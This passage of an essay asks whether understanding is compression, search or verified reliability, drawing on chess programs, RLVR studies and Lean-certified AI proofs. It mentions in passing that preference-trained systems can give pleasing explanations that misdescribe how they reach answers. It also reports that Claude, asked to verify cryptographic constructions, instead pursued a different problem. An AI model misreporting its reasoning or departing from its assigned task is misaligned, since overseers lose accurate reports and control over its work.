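The last column is a problem for the identity claim. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so a gigabyte of text compressed with it becomes 140 times larger once the model's size is counted. According to *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Hutter's contest, today's systems would have to compress a very large amount of text before the savings offset their size. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves a hundredth of a bit on each byte of text would need about 800 terabytes of text to make up the difference. There is still a good reason to count the model's size, since a model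 that contained the file could give it probability 1 and compress it to nothing.

Supporters of the compression view reply that the sender need not send the trained model. Sender and receiver can both start with the same short training program and untrained network, then train the network on each piece of data as it arrives, using it to predict the next piece. The description then includes the program but none of the billions of trained parameters. This removes most of the penalty for size but still penalises a system that only memorises, because such a system predicts the next piece badly. However, the method is slow, and Delétang and colleagues judged that it required too much computation for their models. The essay instead favours scoring models on text that people write after the models are finished, which the models cannot have stored.

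### Kepler and the stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, accept that understanding and compression go together but deny that they are the same thing. On their definition, a system understands a domain if it has an inner model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps it predict and compress data from that domain. They take understanding to be the possession of this model and call compression its "representational shadow", an effect that arises because a system doesn't need to store separately the data it can predict with the model.

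The central example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of these observations to three laws of planetary motion. A clever stenographer could also have shortened the catalogue by abbreviating recurring terms. Both found real regularities, but Kepler's were in the motion of the planets and the stenographer's were in the way Brahe wrote things down. Kepler could therefore predict where Venus would be next month, while the stenographer could only shorten another catalogue in the same notation. The same data can be compressible for quite different reasons, so we can't tell what someone has understood just from the fact that they compressed it.

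Defenders of the identity claim can reply that each new night of observations takes as much shorthand as the last, whereas Kepler's laws need stating only once and leave only small corrections to record. If the catalogue grows long enough, the shortest description will have to include something like Kepler's laws. That seems right, but it concerns the best possible compression of a very large amount of data. An overseer has only the score of a particular system, and Chaitin's result means that nobody can usually tell how close that score is to the best possible.

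Wilkenfeld's definition also ranks Kepler far above the stenographer, because Kepler can generate much more useful information about planets. But it seems to imply that someone who memorised the catalogue in shorthand understands the planets slightly better than someone who memorised it in full. Queloz and Beckmann avoid that result.

A zip program compresses text without any grasp of what the text is about. It does this by exploiting patterns, such as repeated strings and common letters, which is why Delétang and colleagues could turn gzip into a crude predictor. The case supports the claim that compression always depends on some structure, but it also shows how weak that claim is. If a zip program meets the standard, then meeting it can't be what a doctor is looking for in diagnostic software.

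The last case comes from logic. Ordinary logic has separate symbols for "and", "or", "not" and "if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that a single symbol meaning "not both", now called the Sheffer stroke (↑), can replace them all, and Jean Nicod later derived a system of logic from one axiom written with it. But formulas get longer. "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and "A if and only if B" takes twelve letters and eleven strokes. In terms of description length, L(M) has gone down and L(D|M) has gone up. Queloz and Beckmann call this a false economy for everyday reasoning. For someone who studies logic itself, however, discovering that one symbol is enough is an advance. Whether a compression counts as understanding therefore depends on what the person is trying to understand.

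The philosopher Paul Humphreys first used the Sheffer stroke in 1993 against a related theory, which equates understanding with explaining more from fewer assumptions. The example does not help to decide between Wilkenfeld and his critics, because his definition gives the same verdict as theirs. Wilkenfeld says that most people can only memorise the Sheffer system by brute force, so it gives them no useful compression. Of the three cases, only the stenographer clearly separates the two accounts. Even there, the accounts differ less than their slogans suggest, since Queloz and Beckmann include compression in their definition and count a more compressed model as deeper understanding, other things being equal.

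### Opaque understanding

Newton's laws are short enough to teach in a lesson and accurate enough to predict the paths of planets, moons and comets. Queloz and Beckmann call this combination elegant understanding. They contrast it with opaque understanding, which has high predictive power but is too complex to communicate. They classify today's neural networks and large climate models as opaque.

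Their explanation begins with why human understanding is so compact. People need models that predict well, fit in memory and can be used in their heads. They also have social needs, since experts have to show others that they know what they are talking about, which matters for trust, and teachers have to pass on what they know through conversation and writing. A few general principles meet these needs much better than thousands of special cases do.

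They express the balance as a quantity for a learner to make as small as possible:

L(future data | M) + λL(M).

The first part is the total surprisal of future data under the model. The second is the model's length, weighted by λ. For people, λ is high because they need models that fit in a human memory or a lecture. For a network trained only to predict, λ is close to zero, since training favors simplicity only as far as it helps to avoid overfitting. If a million small adjustments each improve the predictions slightly, training will keep them all. Queloz and Beckmann therefore expect such training to produce opaque understanding.

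This argument is about what to expect, and it allows for exceptions. If a subject follows a simple law, a network trained to predict it might arrive at something close to that law. Developers also train most current products further by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer. This adds some pressure to explain things clearly, but a system can learn to give explanations that people like but that don't describe how it reaches its answers.

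Krenn and colleagues believed that a machine that truly understands something should always be able to explain it to us. If opaque understanding is possible, they were wrong, and an overseer who required a short, principled explanation would then reject some systems with accurate inner models. They could also accept a worse system that had learned to recite textbook principles.

### How people and language models group words

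Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, directly compared compression in people and in language models. They used three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. People in these studies had judged how well items fitted a category, such as whether a robin is a good example of a bird. The researchers then extracted embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words, from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose embeddings they could not access.

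They first grouped the words by how close their embeddings were, and compared these groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

They then tested whether the models also captured what makes a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. They measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name and compared the ranking with people's ratings of typicality. For most models the correlation was below 0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models had roughly the right categories but little of the structure within them.

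Shani and colleagues measured the trade-off between compression and meaning by adding two quantities. The first is how many bits of information a word's group gives about which word it is, which is lower when the groups are few and large. The second is the average squared distance between the words in a group and the group's centre, which represents lost meaning. A lower total means a more efficient grouping. The models' groups had lower totals than the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models are biased towards statistical compression, while people keep apparently inefficient categories because these support flexible reasoning.

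If that is right, it counts against the identity claim, since the more efficient compressor misses distinctions that people find important. But the measure favours the models, because the sorting method forms groups by reducing the distances between words and the centre of their group, which is half of what the total measures. Human categories were not chosen to do well on it. The test of typicality is also indirect, because a model whose embeddings don't place robins closer to "bird" than penguins might still answer correctly if asked which is the more typical bird.

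Shani and colleagues also tested whether models with more efficient groupings scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and report no correlation. Their two coefficients, −0.20 and 0.51, have opposite signs, so the result is weak evidence either way.

Their conclusion is compatible with Queloz and Beckmann's claim that people are the ones under pressure to compress. Shani and colleagues measure how tightly a model groups words but not how large the model is, while Queloz and Beckmann expect machines to use many parameters. A system can group words tightly and still need billions of parameters to do it.

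### What an overseer can infer from good compression

Good compression is strong evidence that a system has found some regularity, because random data almost never compress. There are far fewer short files than long ones, so most long files have no short version. A compression program chosen in advance can shorten fewer than one in 500,000 of all possible files of a given length by 20 bits or more. The simple formula for falling objects saved 14,800 bits, which is too many to be luck. However, the saving may come from stored answers unless the model's size is counted as part of the compressed data or the data are new to the model.

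The number of bits saved does not show which regularity a system uses. Suppose half the patients in a hospital's records have a certain disease, so that listing 1,000 diagnoses takes 1,000 bits. Take again a diagnostic system that tracks how the disease produces symptoms and one that relies on a phrase in the doctors' notes. If each gives the diagnosis it predicts a probability of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, each compresses the 1,000 diagnoses to about 286 bits.

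At a second hospital, doctors use the phrase equally often for patients with and without the disease. The first system still needs about 286 bits there. The second is right only half the time but just as confident as before, so it needs about 2,200 bits, more than twice as many as a plain list. An overseer could not have told from the first hospital's figures which system would fail.

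## The view that search is a substitute for understanding

A system can search successfully without finding any regularity in its data, whereas a system that compresses its data must have found some, even if it is only a habit of phrasing in the doctors' notes. For example, a program can find the square root of 1,369 by squaring 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches that number. Its answer is right whenever it stops, though it has no insight into square roots. Some researchers think that much of AI's success comes from this kind of search, and that a machine with enough attempts and a way to recognise a good one can do without understanding. Their opponents reply that search solves hard problems only when something steers it towards promising candidates, and that a sense of what to try is a large part of understanding.

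### How developers buy skill

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Many researchers had expected that a machine would need the abilities people use in chess to do this, such as planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why Deep Blue didn't need them. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person's skill at it is good evidence of a general ability to learn. Deep Blue played well because engineers had given it rules for judging positions and a fast way of searching through moves and replies. The program could do nothing else, and what its builders had learned was useful only for similar board games.

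Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill without making a system any better at handling what is new. They can build in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or add training data. He imagines a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good action, and handles a new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well. Adding more would improve its play, but it would be no better at handling situations unlike any it had stored. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI opened it to the public, it took only days for players who were not champions to find reliable ways to beat it.

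Computation is a natural third way to increase a system's skill. A developer who rents more computers can let a search examine more candidates, which will improve its results even if nothing else about the system changes.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. He formalizes this definition using the mathematics of program length that Chaitin applied to theories, and he designed a set of puzzles, ARC, to measure it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a test based on one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than intelligence.

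An overseer might object on more practical grounds that a hospital wants correct diagnoses, and that a program whose settings no longer change will acquire no new skills after the hospital buys it. Chollet himself says that a score on a task is a good measure when the task, exactly as specified, is all anyone wants from the system. He thinks it fails when the system has to deal with situations its creators did not plan for, and the doctor's odd case is one of these.

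### A thousand tries and a checker

Suppose a system has a probability p of answering a problem correctly on each try, and the tries are independent. The probability that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A system that is right once in 1,000 tries has p = 0.001. The table shows how often it delivers a correct answer when a checker looks for a correct one among its answers, and when someone picks one of them at random.

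| Tries | With a checker | Without a checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.1% |

If this very poor system has 5,000 tries and a checker, a user who sees only the final answers could not tell it from one that is right 99.3% of the time on the first attempt. However, the checker has to be strict. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, 1,000 tries will produce about ten accepted wrong answers and one right one, so an accepted answer has only about a one in eleven chance of being correct.

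Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of bugs in real software projects. Their model, the now old DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one try at each. With 250 tries at each and no gain in skill, it fixed 56% of them at least once, compared with 43% for the best single-try system at the time.

The same figures also show a limit to repeated tries. If the model had a 15.9% chance of fixing each fault on each try, 250 tries would have fixed practically all of them. Its chances must have varied widely, from fairly high for some faults to close to zero for most of the 44% it never fixed. More tries can't help when the chance is zero, and when it is one in a million, 1,000 tries raise the chance of success only to 0.1%.

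### Knowing what to try

The formula takes p as given, but opponents of the substitution view start by asking where p comes from. A language model builds its answer from tokens, typically choosing each from a list of around 100,000, so there are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of just 20 tokens. A program that picked tokens at random would almost certainly never find a correct one, however good its checker. A model that is right once in 1,000 tries has therefore done nearly all the narrowing before the search begins.

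Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three by each side, means examining up to 30⁶, or 729 million, positions. Looking ten moves ahead means up to 590 trillion. At 70 million positions a second, a program would need about ten seconds to look six moves ahead and more than three months to look ten moves ahead. Chess programs therefore skip lines that cannot affect their choice, and they evaluate the position at the end of a line instead of playing on to checkmate, so a program that evaluates positions better can examine fewer of them.

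IBM gave Deep Blue's speed as about 200 million positions a second. The other two speeds in the table come from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced DeepMind's program AlphaZero and matched it against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs.

| Program | Positions per second | Source of its judgement |
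|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | about 200 million | rules written by engineers |
| Stockfish (2017) | 70 million | rules written by engineers |
| AlphaZero | 80,000 | a neural network trained on games against itself |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 875 times fewer positions a second. That ratio overstates the difference in computation, because AlphaZero's network does much more arithmetic for each position. But the result still refutes the simple idea that the program that searches more positions plays better. Chollet could reply that AlphaZero acquired its judgement by playing many millions of games against itself, far more than any person could play in a lifetime.

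### From search to immediate judgement

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search then runs several hundred simulations from that position. Each simulation follows a line of moves, favouring those that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has seldom visited. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the running average for every move on the line. At the end, AlphaZero plays the move that the search visited most.

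During training, the search also corrects the network. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.1, but the search finds trouble after A and makes 280 of its 400 visits to B and 80 to A. Training then pushes the network's probability for B towards 0.7 and its probability for A towards 0.2. For each position, the training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

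where z is the result of the game, v is the result the network predicted, π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a, and p(a) is the probability that the network gave it. The second part is the average surprisal of the search's choices, so the network learns to expect what the search found. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better targets for the network. The rules of chess act as a checker throughout, because they settle who won.

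After enough rounds, the network can often immediately pick out a move that once took hundreds of simulations to find. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far this can go by training a network to play with no explicit search. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. Computing the resulting estimates of the chance of winning, about 15 billion in all, would have taken a single machine 24 years. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move once and picks the highest-rated one, without working through any replies.

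The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, against 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it cannot have looked up most of the answers. However, its rating against other programs was only 2,299. In overwhelmingly winning positions it drifted between different ways to win, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among its top moves there. A network might also look ahead internally without any explicit search, and other researchers have found signs of this in a different chess network.

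Later work suggests that the absorbed judgement works less well in unfamiliar positions than the search it came from. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network on data that excluded all positions that arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. All the network's moves were legal on ordinary positions, and 96% were legal on the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. On invented boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. In full games of Chess960, the network was weaker than programs that search.

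A program that searches can calculate afresh from the rules when the starting position is strange, so in this case search is more robust. But search also has limits. In the variant called Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. Stockfish cannot play Horde because it is built to pursue checkmate, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use a version with other rules built in.

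In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for human chess ideas in the internal activity of the network that Ruoss and colleagues had trained. They trained simple classifiers on ordinary positions to recognise ideas such as a well-supported advanced knight. For that idea, the accuracy of their best method fell from 84% on ordinary positions to 72% on Chess960. Across all six ideas and three methods, the falls in their table range from 1 to 12 percentage points, although their summary puts them at 10–20%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the classifiers had not been trained on Chess960 either, so some of the fall may be due to them rather than the network.

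### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If search produced only isolated good moves, nobody could learn anything general from it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AlphaZero had acquired ideas that strong players lacked but could learn. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had already found many familiar human concepts in AlphaZero's network, even though it had never seen a human game.

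They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each, they took the line of play that the search preferred and compared it with lines it had rated lower. A position produces a long list of numbers inside the network, its activations. The researchers looked for a direction v in this space, using as few of the numbers as possible, such that

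v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. A direction that satisfies this condition is a candidate for whatever idea made the first line better.

Most candidates were useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and kept the concept only if the earlier version then did better on others it had not seen. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder, keeping only the concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce better than patterns from human games could.

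Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, then took part in three phases. First, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, with no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

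| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster chose. The reason for the detour becomes clear several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, and would be losing if the pawn had stayed at home. The idea therefore includes what would happen if the pawn had not advanced, which is more than a record that a certain move worked.

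Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and the sample is very small. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight would have been rises about one time in eighteen. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, which would have tested this. It did include such a comparison for the student networks, and those trained on random positions improved much less.

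The results still count against the view that search produces only answers, because something in AlphaZero carried over to puzzles that the grandmasters had not seen. It is less clear how much of the understanding was AlphaZero's. Krenn and colleagues credited the researchers, not their program, with understanding the surprising quantum experiment it had found, and one could likewise credit grandmasters who work out an idea from examples. But Schut and colleagues found their concepts as directions inside AlphaZero's network, and another network could learn from the examples without any human insight. The directions do come from lines of play that the search had selected, so the study doesn't show what could have been learned from the network without search.

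### Whether language models gain ability or only consistency

Developers now train language models in a way that somewhat resembles AlphaZero's training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces several answers to a problem, a checker marks each right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes them quicker to find answers they could already produce.

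Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. To estimate it, they draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and work out the probability that a random k of the n include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. They average this over all the problems. Pass@1 is the ordinary score for a single answer, while pass@256 indicates what a model can reach with plenty of search and a perfect checker. The table gives their results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the mathematics problems used in training and on new problems from the same collection.

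| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training made the model much better at its first attempt but slightly worse when it had 256 attempts. After step 150, the first-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. Yue and colleagues also found that the original model overtook the trained one, given enough attempts, on programming and visual problems and in models of up to 32 billion parameters. On a 30-problem mathematics contest, the original model solved 23 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved.

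Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's answers to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one collection, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of the problems. Training on a stronger model's worked answers, by contrast, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

The small number of answers sampled helps explain the pattern. Yue and colleagues drew eight answers per problem at each step, and a common form of this training rewards an answer only if it is better than the average of its group. If all eight are wrong, none is reinforced. For a problem the model gets right once in 1,000 tries, all eight will be wrong more than 99% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur in such problems. In a study of 3,000 problems, ordinary training lost rare correct answers the original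 model could produce, while a method that kept the model close to its original behaviour on risky problems preserved them.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this account of standard training but disputes that it applies to all reinforcement learning. If standard training stalls because the model never solves the hardest problems and so has no success to learn from, then outside structure, such as a curriculum, can make the reward informative again. The paper proposes a fair criterion for new ability, which is that the trained model can solve problems the original model could not solve with the same large number of tries. By that criterion, the limit comes from the standard training method rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much more training would overcome the limit, and their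 results on small models are weak evidence about the largest ones.

They had to explain why systems like AlphaZero improved so far beyond their starting point. They argue that a board game offers few moves and the network starts from nothing, whereas a language model faces a vast number of possible answers, and departures from what it already tends to write mostly produce nonsense. But the contrast is less sharp than it looks, because an untrained chess network can also stumble on any legal move. In a sense, AlphaZero's training also only made existing moves more likely, but it made long runs of good moves routine when they had been practically impossible. Whether a system "already had" an ability depends on how many tries one allows, and a doctor who receives one answer about one patient has good reason to count only the first.

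### What happens when the search budget is cut

The two sides make different predictions about what happens when a system is allowed less search. If search substitutes for understanding, performance should collapse towards chance as the number of tries or simulations falls. If search mainly refines a judgement the system already has, performance should fall but stay well above chance.

Ruoss and colleagues measured this for AlphaZero and for Leela Chess Zero, an open program with the same design. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. The middle column shows each program's rating when it only compares the positions one move ahead, and the last column shows its rating when it plays the move its network gives the highest probability.

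| Program | 400 simulations | One move ahead | Network's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2,470 | 1,992 | 1,777 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,858 | 2,418 | 2,292 |

Search matters, since AlphaZero looking one move ahead could expect to score only about 6% of the points against AlphaZero with 400 simulations. But its network's first choices solved 56% of the puzzles from start to finish, whereas a player choosing legal moves at random would usually get the first move wrong. Leela looking one move ahead was almost as strong as AlphaZero with its full search, so better judgement can replace a good deal of search.

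The results of Yue and colleagues allow the same comparison for language models. When the budget on new problems was cut from 256 tries to one, the original model's success rate fell from 69.1% to 10.2%, a loss of 85% of its successes. The rate for the model with 450 steps of training fell from 63.9% to 28.3%, a loss of 56%. The original model scores slightly higher with 256 tries, but its larger drop shows that it depends more on search and a checker.

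An overseer can run this test without looking inside a system, provided the supplier lets them set the budget. Many products don't allow this, and may make several attempts but show only one. A small drop in performance also has more than one explanation. LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, does no search, so cutting its budget wouldn't affect its performance.

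## The view that trust needs checking, not understanding

An overseer can cut a system's search budget to find out how much its success depends on search. Some philosophers would question whether the overseer needs to know this. If a hospital can confirm each diagnosis, or has good evidence that its software is nearly always right, it can use the answers without deciding whether the software understands anything.

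The philosopher Philipp Koralus holds a blunt version of this position. According to Queloz and Beckmann, he wrote in 2022 that competence is "what is worth caring about in the notion of understanding", and that we should concentrate on it from now on, in people and in machines. His position can hold even if the ability view is false and understanding involves more than abilities, as long as the rest makes no practical difference.

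Queloz and Beckmann agree that people who look for someone with understanding ultimately want lasting competence. But they object that competence is hard to observe. We usually see a small part of anyone's past work, most of it routine, and a skill that looks stable may fail once the cases vary. They suggest that people came to care about understanding as a proxy for competence because it is easier to probe for. They therefore disagree with Koralus mostly about measurement. An overseer who could establish competence directly, or check every answer, would not need to probe for understanding.

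### Relying on a process that nobody can follow

A computer simulation of the climate runs through far more steps than any scientist could inspect. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a process essentially epistemically opaque, meaning that human limits prevent anyone from knowing every step that bears on whether the result is right. If scientists had to follow the steps to believe a result, they could not believe their own simulations.

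Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, propose a view they call computational reliabilism. They argue that a researcher has good grounds to believe a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapt this from Alvin Goldman's general theory of justified belief and borrow his example of an espresso machine, whose user doesn't have to know how it works. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup is likely to be good too. A bad machine may make an equally good cup by luck, but that cup is little evidence of what tomorrow's will be like.

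In Goldman's theory, the drinker doesn't even have to know that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek think scientists need more than that, and give four sources of evidence:

- Verification establishes that the program correctly carries out the mathematical model, and validation that the model fits the world closely enough for its intended use.
- Robustness analysis compares different models of the same thing. One group simulated a flu-like epidemic in Italy in two ways, first person by person and then as populations linked by travel. If two such different models agree, the result probably doesn't come from a simplification in one of them.
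- The record of past successes and failures counts as well.
- So does expert judgement, though by itself it is weak.

Each source has to be reliable in its turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of support ends.

None of this requires the simulation to understand the climate or the epidemic. But Durán and Formanek claim only that a process that is reliable in one situation will probably be reliable in a similar one. The doctor with the odd case can't tell which earlier cases are similar to hers, so a reliable process may still leave her without an answer.

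Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and argues that reliability requires more than a good track record. His example is a neural network from 2016 that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals by facial features. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a common measure of accuracy. When its makers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was more than overfitting. Durán replies that they still had no grounds for believing that anyone was a criminal because of their face. Inspecting the network would not have given them any, because it would only have shown which facial features produced the classifications.

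This seems right, but the argument depends on what people already know about faces and crime. Someone who knew nothing about either would have seen a high score and a sensible control experiment. Under computational reliabilism, the machine doesn't have to understand its subject, but somebody has to understand it well enough to recognise a reliable method.

### What Lean checks

If a checker can test each answer, the process that produces the answers doesn't need to be reliable. A model that is right one time in 1,000 is good enough, given a strict checker and enough tries. Mathematics has the best checkers, and in 2026 AI systems used one of them, the proof assistant Lean, to certify proofs that resolved problems open for decades.

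A Lean user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user defines an even number as twice some whole number. The user then writes the two numbers as 2j and 2k, adds them to get 2j + 2k, and rewrites this as 2(j + k), which is even by definition. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, a few basic axioms or theorems it has already checked. If any step doesn't, Lean rejects the proof.

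Lean's kernel applies the same rules whether a proof came from a mathematician's insight or a program's millionth attempt. Lean therefore suits the view that trust needs only checking, but for the same reason a Lean certificate is no evidence about how the prover found the proof.

### A conjecture that experts came to understand

In 2019 two mathematicians, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, thought they had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a central problem in quantum computing theory. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, had posed the problem with Andris Ambainis about a decade earlier. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson recorded that Keller and Klein withdrew the proof after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one of its lemmas.

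The problem is whether a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits while reading the string exponentially fewer times than an ordinary computer. After T reads, the probability that the quantum computer outputs yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if the value of such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit must have a sizeable influence on it, however many bits there are. A bit's influence is the average, over all inputs, of the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips.

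PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits, each 0 or 1:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. An ordinary computer estimating f should therefore read x₄ first. If x₄ is 1, f lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and if it is 0, f lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The computer then reads the most influential remaining bit, and continues until f hardly varies with the unread bits. If the conjecture is true, there is always an influential bit left to read until that point, so the ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one on most strings without exponentially more reads.

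PSI (Physical Superintelligence) is a startup whose research system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. Four specialists, who had proved a special case that August, then read the proof, sent comments and wrote an exposition for other experts.

Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote about it in November. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives two reasons for believing it anyway: the Lean certificate, and the fact that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The contrast with 2019 favours the checking view, because Keller and Klein presumably thought they understood their own argument, which was wrong.

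Aaronson's second reason still relies on someone's understanding, but a result released a month earlier had no such support. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to optimisation problems. That proof had a Lean certificate, though some of the others did not. The next day Aaronson wrote on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for years, but she couldn't read the paper without help from an AI model, which gathered claims for her from across the text. The certificate was good reason to accept the theorem when even she couldn't follow the proof.

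### What people added to the 3SUM proof

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. A related problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Researchers had long assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

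*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. For a million numbers, the change from n² to n^1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, but the new method's enormous fixed overhead would outweigh that saving, so nobody is likely to run it to save time. The result matters because it shows that the barrier does not exist, and because the technique may work elsewhere.

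An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude, the company's model, to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. Claude instead found the new algorithm, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified, strengthened and extended it.

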